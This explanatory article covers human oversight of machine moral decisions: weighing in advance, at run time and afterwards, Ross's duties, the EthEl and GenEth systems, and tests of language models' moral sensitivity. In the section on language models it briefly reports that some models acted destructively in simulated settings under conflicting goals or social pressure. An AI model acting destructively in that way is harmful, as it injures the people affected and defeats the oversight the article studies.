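# Human oversight of machine moral decisions: weighing before, during and after the act

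## What moral weighing is, and the three times at which it can be done

Human oversight of machine moral decisions covers how people instruct, watch, correct and judge a machine whose actions can harm or wrong someone. It is part of machine ethics, which studies how to make machines' own behaviour ethically acceptable, and it borrows from engineering, where people have supervised automatic plants and aircraft for decades. Oversight becomes difficult when every action open to the machine has a moral drawback, because someone or something then has to decide which drawback to accept. People can decide before the machine starts work, by writing down principles. The machine, or a person supervising it, can decide when the case comes up. People can also judge the act afterwards and change the machine's instructions.

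### A refused dose

For example, a care home resident might refuse a tablet that a robot brings him. The robot can accept the refusal, remind him later, or notify a nurse, and there is a reason against each. If it accepts, the missed dose may make him ill. If it keeps reminding him, it badgers an adult who has already answered. If it notifies a nurse, it involves someone with authority over him when he didn't ask for her, and it takes her away from somebody else.

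The robot is modelled on EthEl, a program that Anderson and Anderson, a philosopher and a computer scientist, describe in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009). They built it to determine when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to contact a supervisor. They trace the difficulty of these decisions to three duties of medical ethics: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid causing him harm and to promote his welfare. A moral conflict arises when such duties favour different actions, so that the agent leaves one of them unmet whatever it does. The conflict is less sharp if the resident is confused or has mistaken the tablet for something else, because respect for his autonomy then gives much less reason to accept his refusal.

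To make such conflicts computable, Anderson and Anderson score each option by how far it satisfies or violates each duty, from −2 for a strong violation to +2 for a strong satisfaction. In one of their cases, a doctor rather than a robot must respond to a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The patient understands the consequences, which may include complications, though probably not severe ones. Accepting his decision scores +2 for autonomy, −1 for avoiding harm and −1 for welfare. Trying to change his mind scores −1, +1 and +1 on the same duties. Anderson and Anderson report that medical ethicists would accept the refusal.

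Accepting scores a total of 0 and trying again scores +1, so a machine that simply added the scores would press the patient, which the ethicists judge to be wrong. For the total to favour accepting, autonomy has to count for more than one and a third times as much as each of the other duties. The description of the case does not supply that number. Anderson and Anderson do not add the scores; a program of theirs learned a decision principle from cases that ethicists had settled, and that principle takes the place of the missing number. Moral weighing means deciding which of several conflicting moral considerations prevails in a case, and the scores alone do not determine this.

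A robot can remind residents to take their medicine without weighing anything. If its rule is "remind twice, ten minutes apart, then notify the nurse", it will respond the same way whether a resident skips a vitamin or his heart medicine, and whether he is lucid or confused when he refuses. Such a rule is easy to check, and the staff always know what the robot will do. But whoever chose two reminders rather than five had some view of how much pestering a missed dose justifies. That person did the weighing, perhaps months before the refusal, without considering this particular resident.

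### Why Ross left the ranking to judgement

The standard account of duties that compete and give way comes from the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross, who calls them prima facie duties in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good* (1930). An act is a prima facie duty if it has some feature, such as fulfilling a promise, that would make it one's actual duty if nothing else morally significant bore on it. It is one's actual duty unless a weightier duty overrides it. Ross apologised for the Latin, which suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false. He meant something objective in the situation, which remains even when the duty is overridden.

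Ross's list, which he did not claim was complete, has duties of fidelity (keeping promises, not lying), reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence (not injuring others). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he later folded justice and self-improvement into beneficence, which leaves five. The list does not include respect for a patient's autonomy, which Anderson and Anderson took from Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). They see the list's ability to change from one field to the next as an advantage of Ross's approach.

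Elsewhere in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* Ross compares a prima facie duty to a force on a body. Gravity gives the body a tendency to move one way, but its actual path depends on all the forces acting on it. The comparison is useful but fails in a way that matters for machines, because physics has a rule for adding forces and Ross held that ethics has none for adding duties. He also noticed that an overridden duty still matters. A person who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve someone's distress still feels compunction and owes some amends to the person who was promised. By the same reasoning, if a robot rightly fetches the nurse against a man's wish, somebody may owe him an explanation.

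Ross bases his argument against ranking duties on what people can know. He holds that a statement is certain only if it is self-evident or follows from self-evident premises. He thinks it is self-evident that keeping a promise tends to be right, but not that a particular act is right all things considered, because the act has features on both sides and an honest person wavers. Nor does the verdict follow from the general duties, since they give only what counts for and against the act, and no principle leads from there to a conclusion. He compares this to judging a poem, whose overall beauty nobody deduces from a list of its beauties and defects. A person can only study the situation until they form "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more pressing, and acting on that opinion means taking a moral risk. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, write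 that Ross denies there is an algorithm for finding the most stringent duty.

Ross offered presumptions about how the duties weigh against each other, but no fixed ratio between them. He thought the duty not to injure others was more binding than the duty to do good. If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, he would keep it, and he thought only a much greater difference could excuse breaking it. But he would miss a trivial appointment to help the victims of an accident.

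Critics have found this unsatisfying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls objected that rational discussion comes to an end without reasonable criteria for weighing principles against each other, and he called such a theory "half a conception". Anderson and Anderson make the more practical objection that people may have no intuition about a case, or different ones, and tend to favour whichever duty lets them do what suits them. A machine has no intuition to consult. Ross replied to critics of this sort that a theory should fit the facts before it is simple, and his account does describe fairly well how thoughtful people decide. But it is of little use to an engineer, whose robot will do one thing or another at the bedside even if philosophers have not found a principle.

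A position between these two is possible. Ross denied that anyone can deduce the verdict, but a care home may still set a ranking for one narrow kind of case. It would then be acting on a considered opinion and taking the same moral risk with every resident at once.

### Which machines weigh at all

An artificial moral agent is a machine that reasons about moral considerations without real-time human input. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, add that it must act on its judgements, including in situations new to it. They distinguish such machines using a classification by the philosopher James Moor. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor starts with anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design, such as a cash machine that pays out the right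 amount. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to the situation and can reach a reasonable resolution when they conflict. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

A pill dispenser with a timer and an alarm is an implicit agent. A care robot that weighs a resident's autonomy against the harm of a missed dose is an explicit agent, even if it cannot handle any other moral question. Formosa and Ryan think people could already build simple agents of this narrow kind.

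Whether a robot can weigh well is a separate question from whether people should let it. Moor observes that a robot may be competent to choose someone's next meal, and that she may still have good reason to prefer choosing for herself. But the human relief effort in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina was so poor that, in his view, a future robot might distribute help more competently and more fairly. The case of the resident with the tablet falls between these examples. The decision concerns his own body, as the choice of a meal does, but he may not be the best judge tonight of what he is refusing.

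### Three times and two parties

Weighing in advance means people settle the weights or principles before the case arises. Weighing at run time means the machine or a supervisor settles the conflict when it arises. Review after the act means people judge a decision the machine has carried out, and may change the instructions. The supervisor is whoever has the job of instructing, watching, overriding or reviewing the machine.

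The supervisor's part has an older counterpart in engineering. In supervisory control, a person sets a computer's goals and adjusts it from time to time, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and motors. The name comes from the likeness to managing staff, who turn general directives into detailed actions and report back in summary. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied such systems in power stations, aircraft and undersea vehicles, divided the supervisor's work into five functions:

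1. Plan: decide what the machine is to achieve and within what limits. The manager of the care home decides which refusals matter.
2. Teach: put the plan into a form the machine can carry out. A technician enters the manager's decision in the robot's instructions.
3. Monitor: watch the machine at work and make small adjustments. A nurse follows the evening round on a screen.
4. Intervene: break into the automatic operation when it goes wrong or meets something unforeseen. The nurse cancels a reminder and goes to the bedside herself.
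5. Learn: draw on the experience to plan better. The staff read through a month of refusals and revise the plan.

The functions form loops of different lengths. Monitoring and small adjustments take moments, an intervention may send the supervisor back to teach the machine something new, and learning changes the plan only slowly. Sheridan was describing the control of machinery, and his scheme fits moral decisions imperfectly. A plant operator can compare a temperature with its set value, but the nurse has no gauge to show whether a refusal was lucid. Still, engineers of the 1980s left unusual situations to people because nobody could put all the criteria for good control into numbers, a reason Ross would have recognised.

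Each of the three times can go with either party, which gives six arrangements for the refused dose.

| Time | People do the weighing | The machine does the weighing | Supervisor's functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | Staff rule that a lucid resident may refuse any low-risk drug. The robot accepts those refusals and notifies a nurse of all others. | A program derives a principle from cases that ethicists have judged. The robot applies it to every refusal. | Plan, teach |
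| At run time | The robot reports the refusal, and a nurse chooses between accepting it and trying again. | The robot compares this resident's autonomy with the likely harm, then accepts, reminds or notifies. | Monitor, intervene |
| After the act | A nurse reads the robot's log, judges that it gave up too soon and changes its instructions. | The robot compares its past choices with what happened to the residents and adjusts its own weights. | Learn |

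The machine's share of the weighing in the top and bottom rows is smaller than it appears, because ethicists supply the answers from which the program derives its principle, and a robot that adjusts its own weights needs a standard of a good outcome, which people will have given it. The approaches in the rows can also be combined. For example, a home can rule on the easy refusals in advance, leave the robot to weigh some of the rest, and read the log on Fridays. One way to combine them is through a normative agenda, a written and revisable statement of a machine's purposes, limits, considerations and conditions for calling a supervisor.

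People can oversee a machine at run time in two ways. A supervisor is in the loop if she must approve each act before the machine carries it out. She is on the loop if the machine acts by itself while she watches and may step in. With the nurse in the loop, the robot proposes to let the refusal stand and waits for her to agree. With the nurse on the loop, the robot lets the refusal stand and notifies her on her screen, and she can send it back to the bedside. When she is in the loop, the resident goes without his tablet while the robot waits for approval, so a slow answer has the same effect as accepting the refusal. When she is on the loop, her silence counts as consent, even if she is busy helping someone else out of the bath.

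Notifying the nurse differs from the robot's other two options because it leaves the weighing to someone else. This is called escalation, in which a machine passes a decision to a supervisor instead of acting on its own judgement. A robot that notifies her of every refusal does no weighing, but if it reports only serious refusals, it has to decide which ones are serious, and the nurse won't see the cases it judged trivial unless she looks for them.

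The care home bought the robot so that a nurse need not stand at every bedside. Suppose it offers medicine to thirty residents four times a day and they refuse one offer in ten. If the nurse decides what to do about every refusal, she gets twelve calls a day and must go and see the resident each time, so the robot does no more about a refusal than call her. If she decides none of them, the robot decides twelve times a day how much weight to give a resident's refusal. How much of the weighing can people keep without losing the benefit of the robot's autonomy?

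## The steps of a moral decision, and which of them people can take over

The answer depends on which part of the decision people want to keep, because weighing is only one of the steps. Suppose the robot offers a man his evening heart tablet and he refuses it by turning his face to the wall. The robot has to notice that this calls for more than its routine. It has to pick out the facts that matter, such as which drug it is and whether he seems confused, and ignore irrelevant ones, such as the television being on. It has to come up with possible responses and weigh them against each other. Then it either carries one out or hands the case to a nurse. If it hands the case over, it must still do something until she answers, such as stay by the bed with the tablet or go on to the next room.

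People can contribute to every step, but what they can do depends on when they do it.

| Step | In advance | At run time | After the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the case has moral stakes | Staff list the events that count, such as a refusal. | A nurse can notice only if she is watching. | Staff find missed cases, if the log recorded them. |
| Pick out the relevant features | Staff say which facts to look for. | A nurse at the bedside sees tonight's facts for herself. | Staff compare the log with what people remember. |
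| Generate options | Staff fix a list. | A nurse may think of something that isn't on it. | Staff add the option that was missing. |
| Weigh the options | Staff write a rule or a ranking. | A nurse decides the case. | Staff judge the decision and change the rule. |
| Act or hand over | Staff set the condition for calling a nurse. | A nurse can take over a case she sees. | Staff count needless calls and missed ones. |
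| Choose what to do while waiting | Staff set a default. | Almost nobody can, since the robot is waiting because no one has answered. | Staff find out what the delay cost. |

Weighing is the easiest step for people to take over. They can do it in advance or at run time, and a nurse can do it at run time without being in the room if she has a good description of the case. Noticing is much harder to take over at run time, because she would have to watch every bedside, which the home bought the robot to avoid. Identifying the relevant features is harder than weighing but easier than noticing. Staff can decide in advance that confusion matters, but only a person or machine at the bedside can find out whether a particular resident is confused that night. Anything staff do afterwards comes too late for that resident, though it may help the next one.

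### Dignum's four placements

In *Responsible Autonomy* (2017), the computer scientist Virginia Dignum asks more broadly who or what makes the decision as a whole. She describes four possibilities: human control, regulation of the environment, an artificial moral agent and random choice.

Under human control, a person is responsible for the decision. Dignum's examples range from an autopilot, which a person supervises, to a "guardian angel" that supervises the person. The person must know enough about the situation when she has to intervene, so the machine still has to find the relevant facts and report them in a form she can understand.

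Under regulation, people build the decision into the machine's surroundings so that the dilemma never comes up. Dignum's example is a smart highway, where the road infrastructure controls the vehicles. Factories have long done something similar. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) point out in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* that industrial robots can seriously injure people but work in a segregated space that only trained staff may enter. A care home could regulate the medicine round by having the robot carry only vitamins while nurses handle the heart tablets. The robot would then never face a patient whose refusal is dangerous, but the nurses still would.

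An artificial moral agent weighs the case itself and can explain its decision in moral terms. Random choice leaves the outcome to chance, on the reasoning that if both options are wrong, it may be better not to choose deliberately. Dignum holds that neither accountability nor responsibility is possible under random choice. Chance also replaces only the weighing of the options. If the robot picked at random among accepting a refusal, reminding the patient and notifying someone, a person would still have made accepting an option for heart medicine. With equal odds, the robot would accept one in three refusals of a heart tablet without telling anyone. A lottery is easier to defend in another of Dignum's cases, where a dispenser has too little medicine for two patients, provided they need it equally.

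The placements also differ in how much time they leave for thought. According to Dignum, regulation lets people do the moral reasoning off-line, before the machine starts work, while an artificial moral agent has to reason in real time. A system under human control also has to reason in real time, and must explain its state to the user as well. A care home can spend months on the question of heart tablets and consult the residents, but a robot at the bedside has seconds. Dignum doubts whether any computer or person could gather and compare everything that an ethical theory requires in that time. This is hardest for theories that judge acts by their consequences, because consequences have no natural end. Someone has to decide how far ahead the machine should look, such as whether to count only the man's blood pressure tonight or also his trust in the staff next month. People can make that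 choice off-line even for a machine that weighs its options in real time.

Regulation might therefore seem better wherever it is available. Dennis and Slavkovik take a similar view of machines whose moral choices are settled beforehand by the designers, because people can examine those choices during development and give assurances about the machine's behaviour. But they add that explicit moral reasoning by the machine is the only design option where the setting is too unpredictable or complex. A care home is partly predictable, since staff know that residents will refuse tablets but cannot list every possible reason.

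### Ethical reasoners that begin halfway

If the machine must do some moral reasoning, it matters which steps existing systems cover. Dennis and Slavkovik survey six kinds of implemented ethical reasoner:

- GenEth, a later program by Anderson and Anderson, learns from ethicists' judgements which of two actions to prefer.
- Arkin's group at Georgia Tech designed an ethical governor for autonomous weapons, which checks any proposed use of lethal force against prohibitions and obligations and blocks it if it breaches one.
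- Winfield's group in Bristol built a consequence engine, which simulates what would happen to the robot and to nearby people after each possible movement.
- ETHAN ranks emergency plans, such as those for an unmanned aircraft, by the seriousness of the principles they would violate.
- HERA tests a formal model of each action against utilitarian or Kantian principles.
- Bringsjord's group uses automated proof to derive a robot's obligations and prohibitions.

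In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) examine four of these families and find that most of the systems only veto or rank plans that an underlying system has suggested, so the ethical component comes in at the weighing step.

The earlier version of the consequence engine divided the robot's surroundings into a grid and evaluated every possible move. For practical reasons, the later version evaluated only a limited number of moves, which the robot's ordinary control system supplied. Dennis and Fisher conclude that the control system was implicitly using ethical considerations when it generated these options. If the control system doesn't supply the move that would stop a person from walking into danger, the ethical component cannot choose it. An inspector who reads the record will see only that the robot picked the best of the options it had.

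Dennis and Fisher also describe a version of GenEth that ran on a simulated robot with six possible actions, including charging itself, reminding a patient to take medicine and notifying an overseer. Suppose a resident refuses his tablet because the last one stuck in his throat. He needs a glass of water, which the robot can't bring him, however it ranks reminding against notifying. Whoever wrote the list of actions may have seen this as an engineering task, but the list limited what the robot could do for him. A nurse who takes over at run time can fetch the water, as long as she doesn't just choose from the robot's list.

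A robot's useful options can include asking a question. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a robot that supports a smoker at home. It might confirm that he knows the dangers and then leave him alone. A medicine robot could likewise ask a resident why he doesn't want his tablet before anyone weighs his autonomy against his health.

The systems also start late in the sense that their developers usually supply the relevant facts. Arkin's group stated that it assumed a weapon could tell its targets apart accurately "despite the fog of war", and it included this information in its test scenarios. Dennis and Slavkovik find that researchers throughout the field make the same assumption but seldom state it. They identify "ethical situation awareness", a machine's ability to gather such information for itself, as an open area of research.

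This assumption limits what formal proofs about these systems establish. To check ETHAN, researchers replaced its planner with a component that generated plans labelled with every combination of violations. They showed that ETHAN chose a plan only if the labels on all the others were worse. The proof covers only how ETHAN weighs the labels, so it would hold even if they were wrong. A related check on the consequence engine predicted how often the robot would rescue a person on a five-by-five grid. The predictions were far from the rates in experiments, largely because the modelled surroundings differed from the real ones.

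### Finding the relevant features in a noisy description

Both surveys date from 2018, before large language models could read a transcript or a nurse's notes and list the moral considerations in them. Such models could in principle find the facts that developers used to supply. Researchers have since tested models on many short moral stories, but the writer of a story has usually done much of the work of selecting the relevant facts by leaving out irrelevant details.

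In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave six language models twelve stories from earlier research. They asked each model to name the morally relevant features, weight them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs without being told which came from a model. They judged four of the six models significantly better than the human respondents at finding the relevant features, and no model significantly worse on any task.

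The researchers prepared twelve new stories for a second experiment, with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. In one, a volunteer for a cat rescue inspects a home. It is a warm day, a train passes and dogs bark. The three children who live there are thin and wear threadbare clothes. He rejects the home, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The story never mentions neglect, so the reader has to notice that the children may matter more than the cat.

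On these stories, 586 raters judged three of the six models significantly worse than the public at finding the relevant features. Kilov and colleagues report the results as log-odds, which convert into the expected share of comparisons a model wins against the human answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 53 per cent on the old stories to 41 per cent on the new ones, and DeepSeek's chat model fell from 54 to 47. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had not differed significantly from people on the old stories, fell to 45. The other three did not differ significantly from people. Two models were also worse at weighting the features, but none was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

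The reversal is real but modest. The human answers had an advantage because the researchers picked the best one for each story from a handful, while using the first answer each model gave. They did this in both experiments, so it does not by itself explain why the models did worse in the second. Professional philosophers scored no better than the public, which may mean that raters were not rewarding expertise.

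A follow-up by largely the same group is more favourable to the models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 stories and added irrelevant details, unrelated emotional anecdotes or old chat histories. They asked eight newer models to list the relevant features with and without these additions, and measured how similar the two lists were in meaning. The average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across models, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated stories. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not the overall meaning of the list.

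This does not overturn the earlier result, because the new test had no human comparison and used different models. The new test measures whether a list stays the same, and a stable list can be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that a model that gave the same generic answer to everything would score perfectly. An average can also hide a serious omission. If four of five features match at 0.9 and the fifth, perhaps that the resident was confused, has no match closer than 0.5, the score is still 0.82.

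A model can also name the right features and still choose badly. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed unrelated anecdotes before simple choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant anecdotes made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, less likely to choose the moral action by over 30 per cent on average. Neutral and pleasant ones lowered its score too, so the extra text may partly have distracted it from the question. GPT-4.1, a far more capable model, showed no significant effect in several comparisons. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) examined morally relevant changes instead. It compared 22 models with a human survey and found that a model that agreed with people about a basic case did not necessarily shift as they did when the circumstances changed.

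None of the tests by Kilov's group covers noticing, because the group prompted the models to look for moral features. A robot on its round gets no such prompt. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, notes that models can fail to identify situations in which human values are violated. The tests do not cover acting either. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models that scored well on moral judgement sometimes acted destructively in simulated settings when they faced conflicting goals or social pressure. A care home that relied on story tests would have evidence about the middle steps of the decision but very little about noticing or acting.

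### Whether a machine can hand over everything

Even if a care home tells its robot to hand over every moral decision, the robot must arguably always make some judgements itself. It has to recognise a moral decision when one arises and decide that the case is worth interrupting a nurse. It also has to choose what to tell her, and she may respond differently to "he refused" than to "he refused and called me by his wife's name". She cannot take over these judgements by asking the robot to consult her about them too, because it would then have to judge when to consult her.

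Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines, consider the proposal that a machine should not act autonomously where people disagree about what is right. They reply that this does not avoid the problem, because deciding not to act also has a moral dimension. A robot that waits by the bed until the nurse answers delays the next resident's medicine as well as this man's. Dignum cites an experiment by Malle and colleagues in which people expected robots to act rather than do nothing, and blamed them more for failing to act.

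The best reply is that people can make these judgements beforehand and leave the robot a crude, cautious test. The robot can follow the rule "Call the nurse if he hasn't swallowed the tablet within five minutes" without any view about autonomy or harm. Staff can also fix the wording of the report and what the robot does while it waits, such as locking the tablet away and carrying on with its round. The regress stops because the robot only runs the test and doesn't have to judge whether to ask for help. Arkin's governor works this way, examining a proposed action only if it involves lethal force. That test is blunt, but nobody has to trust the machine to judge what is morally serious.

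The reply shows that deferral need not rest on the machine's moral judgement, but deferral will still be incomplete, because a crude test catches only what its designers foresaw. Dennis and Fisher describe a healthcare version of the governor, which monitors people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers and uses cues such as raised voices to decide when to intervene. A caregiver who humiliates a patient quietly would not trigger that cue. In the care home, a man who swallowed a tablet while protesting that it wasn't his would pass the five-minute test, even though he might be right.

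Caution also adds to the nurse's work. If residents are asleep, out of the room or hidden from the camera at another twelve offers, the swallowing test raises her daily calls from twelve to 24. The home could do without recognition by requiring a nurse to approve every offer and every response, but she would then have at least 120 approvals a day to give. How readily the robot should call is a separate question, but no setting is cautious for everyone, since even a cautious test puts the risk of a missed dose ahead of whatever the nurse was doing.

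Even with the best test, the robot must apply the staff's words to what its sensors detect. It has to judge whether the man swallowed the tablet or tucked it into his cheek, which is a question of fact, though a mistake may harm him. How much moral judgement the robot must also make depends on the words the staff chose. "Has not swallowed" requires almost none, and "seems confused" requires some. If the staff wrote "a serious refusal", the robot makes most of the moral judgement they meant to make themselves.

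## Fixing the weights in advance

If the staff don't want the robot to judge what counts as "a serious refusal", they have to judge it themselves before the medicine round starts. They can write a principle that covers every refusal, or decide some example cases and have a program derive a principle that fits their answers. The robot must still find out what the resident is refusing and whether he is lucid, but the staff have already decided how much a missed dose counts against his wishes.

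The Andersons, who built EthEl, began with a written principle. Their earliest program applied act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone it affects. For each person, the program multiplied the intensity of the expected pleasure or displeasure, on a scale from −2 to 2, by its duration and probability, and added up the results. Suppose that accepting a refusal gives the resident an even chance of four hours of mild discomfort, which scores −1 × 4 × 0.5 = −2. If notifying the nurse is certain to annoy him badly for half an hour, that scores −2 × 0.5 × 1 = −1, so the robot should notify her. His right to refuse affects the sum only through his annoyance. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (2011), the Andersons object that the theory ignores rights and what people deserve, and they prefer Ross's plural duties.

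But Ross gave no weights for his duties, and weights are hard to write from scratch. A nurse may be sure what to do about each of ten patients who refuse treatment and still be unable to state the rule she is following. The Andersons therefore wrote a program to look for the rule.

### Deriving a principle from settled cases

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) introduced a project by an ethicist and two computer scientists. They started with the dilemma behind the antibiotic case, in which a health-care worker must either accept a competent adult's refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Their program, MedEthEx, used the same three duties and scale, which allow 18 possible cases of the dilemma. Given the answers to four, it derived the principle that the worker should challenge the patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting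 it would either violate the duty to avoid harm in any way or severely violate the duty to do good.

The principle also gave the right answer in the other 14 cases. The Andersons believe nobody had stated it before, although ethicists' judgements had implied it. Learning it from four examples is a good result, but the problem was small enough to list every possible case. The right answers also came from one book on medical decisions, by the ethicists Buchanan and Brock, and the Andersons assumed that other ethicists would agree with the book.

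Their later program, GenEth, can take on any dilemma between two actions. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe an action as a list of scores, one for each duty. A case is the difference between two such lists. Subtracting the worse action from the one that ethicists prefer gives a positive case, and subtracting them the other way round gives a negative case. A principle consists of one or more clauses, each of which sets a minimum difference for each duty. Action *a* is preferable to action *b* if at least one clause *j* satisfies

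Δd₁ ≥ v₁ⱼ and Δd₂ ≥ v₂ⱼ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙⱼ

where Δdᵢ is how much better *a* does than *b* on duty *i*, and vᵢⱼ is the minimum that clause *j* sets for that duty. A minimum of 1 means that *a* must do better on the duty, while a minimum of −1 means that it may do slightly worse.

GenEth starts with minimums so low that the principle covers every positive and negative case. It raises them step by step until the principle covers no negative cases. If this also excludes a positive case, the program adds a clause for that case and raises the new minimums in the same way. It stops when the principle covers all the positive cases and none of the negative ones. This technique, inductive logic programming, produces rules that a person can read.

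### The refused tablet in numbers

One of the Andersons' examples is a patient who refuses a medicine that would only make him a little more comfortable. The first row below gives the scores for this case from Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. The other two rows are invented to show how the method would continue. Each row lists the scores for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, in that order.

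| Refused tablet | Notify the nurse | Accept the refusal | Ethicists' answer | Positive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small comfort | 0, 1, −2 | 0, −1, 2 | Accept | 0, −2, 4 |
| Heart medicine | 1, 1, −2 | −1, −1, 2 | Notify | 2, 2, −4 |
| Steadies his hands so that he can paint | 0, 2, −2 | 0, −2, 2 | Notify | 0, 4, −4 |

Given only the first case, the program has to cover (0, −2, 4) and exclude its reverse, (0, 2, −4), which it can do by raising the minimum for autonomy to −3. The resulting principle permits anything that isn't four points worse for autonomy, so the robot would accept a refusal of heart medicine too.

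The second case corrects this. Its reverse, (−2, −2, 4), wrongly fits the principle, so the program raises the minimum for avoiding harm to −1. The principle must still cover the case itself, (2, 2, −4), so the program adds a clause under which an action is preferable if it does at least one point better on avoiding harm. The robot now notifies the nurse about the heart tablet.

It would still accept a refusal of the third tablet, because no case so far has involved a large loss of benefit. If the ethicists disagree, they enter the third case and the program arrives at three clauses. One action is preferable to another if:

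- it does at least 1 better on avoiding harm; or
- it does at least 3 better on doing good; or
- it does no more than 1 worse on avoiding harm, 3 worse on doing good and 3 worse on autonomy.

These clauses take the place of the number missing from the antibiotic case, but they don't set an exchange rate between duties. Here, a large gain in benefit always outweighs a four-point loss of autonomy, and a small gain never does.

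The robot can also remind the resident, and the three cases don't determine where reminding ranks. Suppose that for the comfort tablet a reminder scores (0, 0, −1). By the third clause, notifying is preferable to reminding, and reminding is preferable to accepting. But notifying is not preferable to accepting, so the robot can't use this preference to sort its options. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, describe the sorting relation as transitive, meaning that if *a* ranks above *b* and *b* above *c*, then *a* ranks above *c*. A preference that fits all the training cases may still not be transitive. In this example, adding the verdict that accepting is better than reminding would fix the order.

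### Cases nobody put in

The Andersons' published example of GenEth concerns a car that may take control from its driver. They gave it six cases, such as a driver who drifts in and out of his lane, one who speeds to a hospital with a passenger, and one who hasn't braked for a person ahead. The program derived five clauses. Under these, one action is preferable to another if:

- it does at least 1 better on staying in lane; or
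- it does at least 1 better on preventing a collision; or
- it does at least 1 better on preventing imminent harm to people; or
- it does at least 1 better on keeping to the speed limit and no more than 1 worse on preventing imminent harm; or
- it does no more than 1 worse on each of staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm.

The principle fits all six cases. But suppose the driver swerves out of his lane to miss a child, and the car could take over and hold the lane. The third clause makes it preferable to leave him alone, but the first makes it preferable to take control, because that keeps the car in its lane, which is all the clause requires. Each action is preferable to the other, so the principle doesn't determine which the car should choose. None of the six cases involved a conflict between keeping to the lane and someone's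 safety, so nothing led the program to qualify the first clause.

Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle drawn from so few cases doesn't cover everything such a car might meet. They expect more cases to refine it, and they call its answers to untested cases provisional. That is reasonable while ethicists are still reading the answers, but a car on the road acts on a provisional answer just as it does on a well-tested one.

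A case may also involve a duty that nobody listed. GenEth partly remedies this. Suppose two residents refuse the same heart tablet, and the developers score both refusals the same. The ethicists want the nurse notified about one man but would accept the other's refusal, because he is dying and has asked to stop treatment. The program detects a contradiction, since two cases with identical scores can't have opposite answers. The ethicists must then either name a further feature that separates the cases or widen the scale to show a difference of degree. Anderson and Anderson describe the list of duties as growing through this dialogue with the ethicist.

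The remedy works only if somebody enters the second man's case. If the robot notifies the nurse aloud and a visitor overhears, it may violate a duty of confidentiality. If all the cases take place in private, no contradiction will reveal that duty. Particularists, who think that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, would doubt that any list of duties could be enough.

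### The principle in a working robot

EthEl used the principle from MedEthEx, with "notify the overseer" in place of "try again". A doctor entered five things for each medicine: when the patient should take it, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how many hours that harm would take to develop, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how many hours would pass before that benefit was lost. The robot used these to work out how the scores changed over time.

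Suppose the harm from a missed heart tablet builds up evenly to 2 points over four hours. After two hours, accepting the refusal scores −1 on avoiding harm. If notifying scores 0, the difference reaches 1, and the robot calls the nurse under the first of the three clauses above. For a drug whose harm takes two days to develop, it would wait a day. The staff don't need a separate rule for waiting times, because each waiting time follows from the doctor's figures and the principle.

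Anderson and Anderson imagine an evening in which the same principle governs EthEl's choices. A resident who is deep in conversation tells her that he will take his tablet later. At that stage the tablet only makes him more comfortable, so she accepts the delay and continues her rounds. She reminds him again when he is close to the point at which, according to his doctor, he will soon be in much pain without it. He ignores her, and she goes to find a nurse. Between the two reminders she fetches a book for someone, and after telling the nurse she goes to recharge her batteries.

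This makes the system more ambitious than a filter that blocks forbidden acts, since the robot looks for the best action at each moment. The Andersons ran a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and believed it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later reported using the approach in a simulated and a real eldercare robot. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) gave the scores below in a demonstration in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*. They also scored each action on avoiding harm, avoiding non-interaction and preventing immobility, and those scores were all 0.

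| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Do good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

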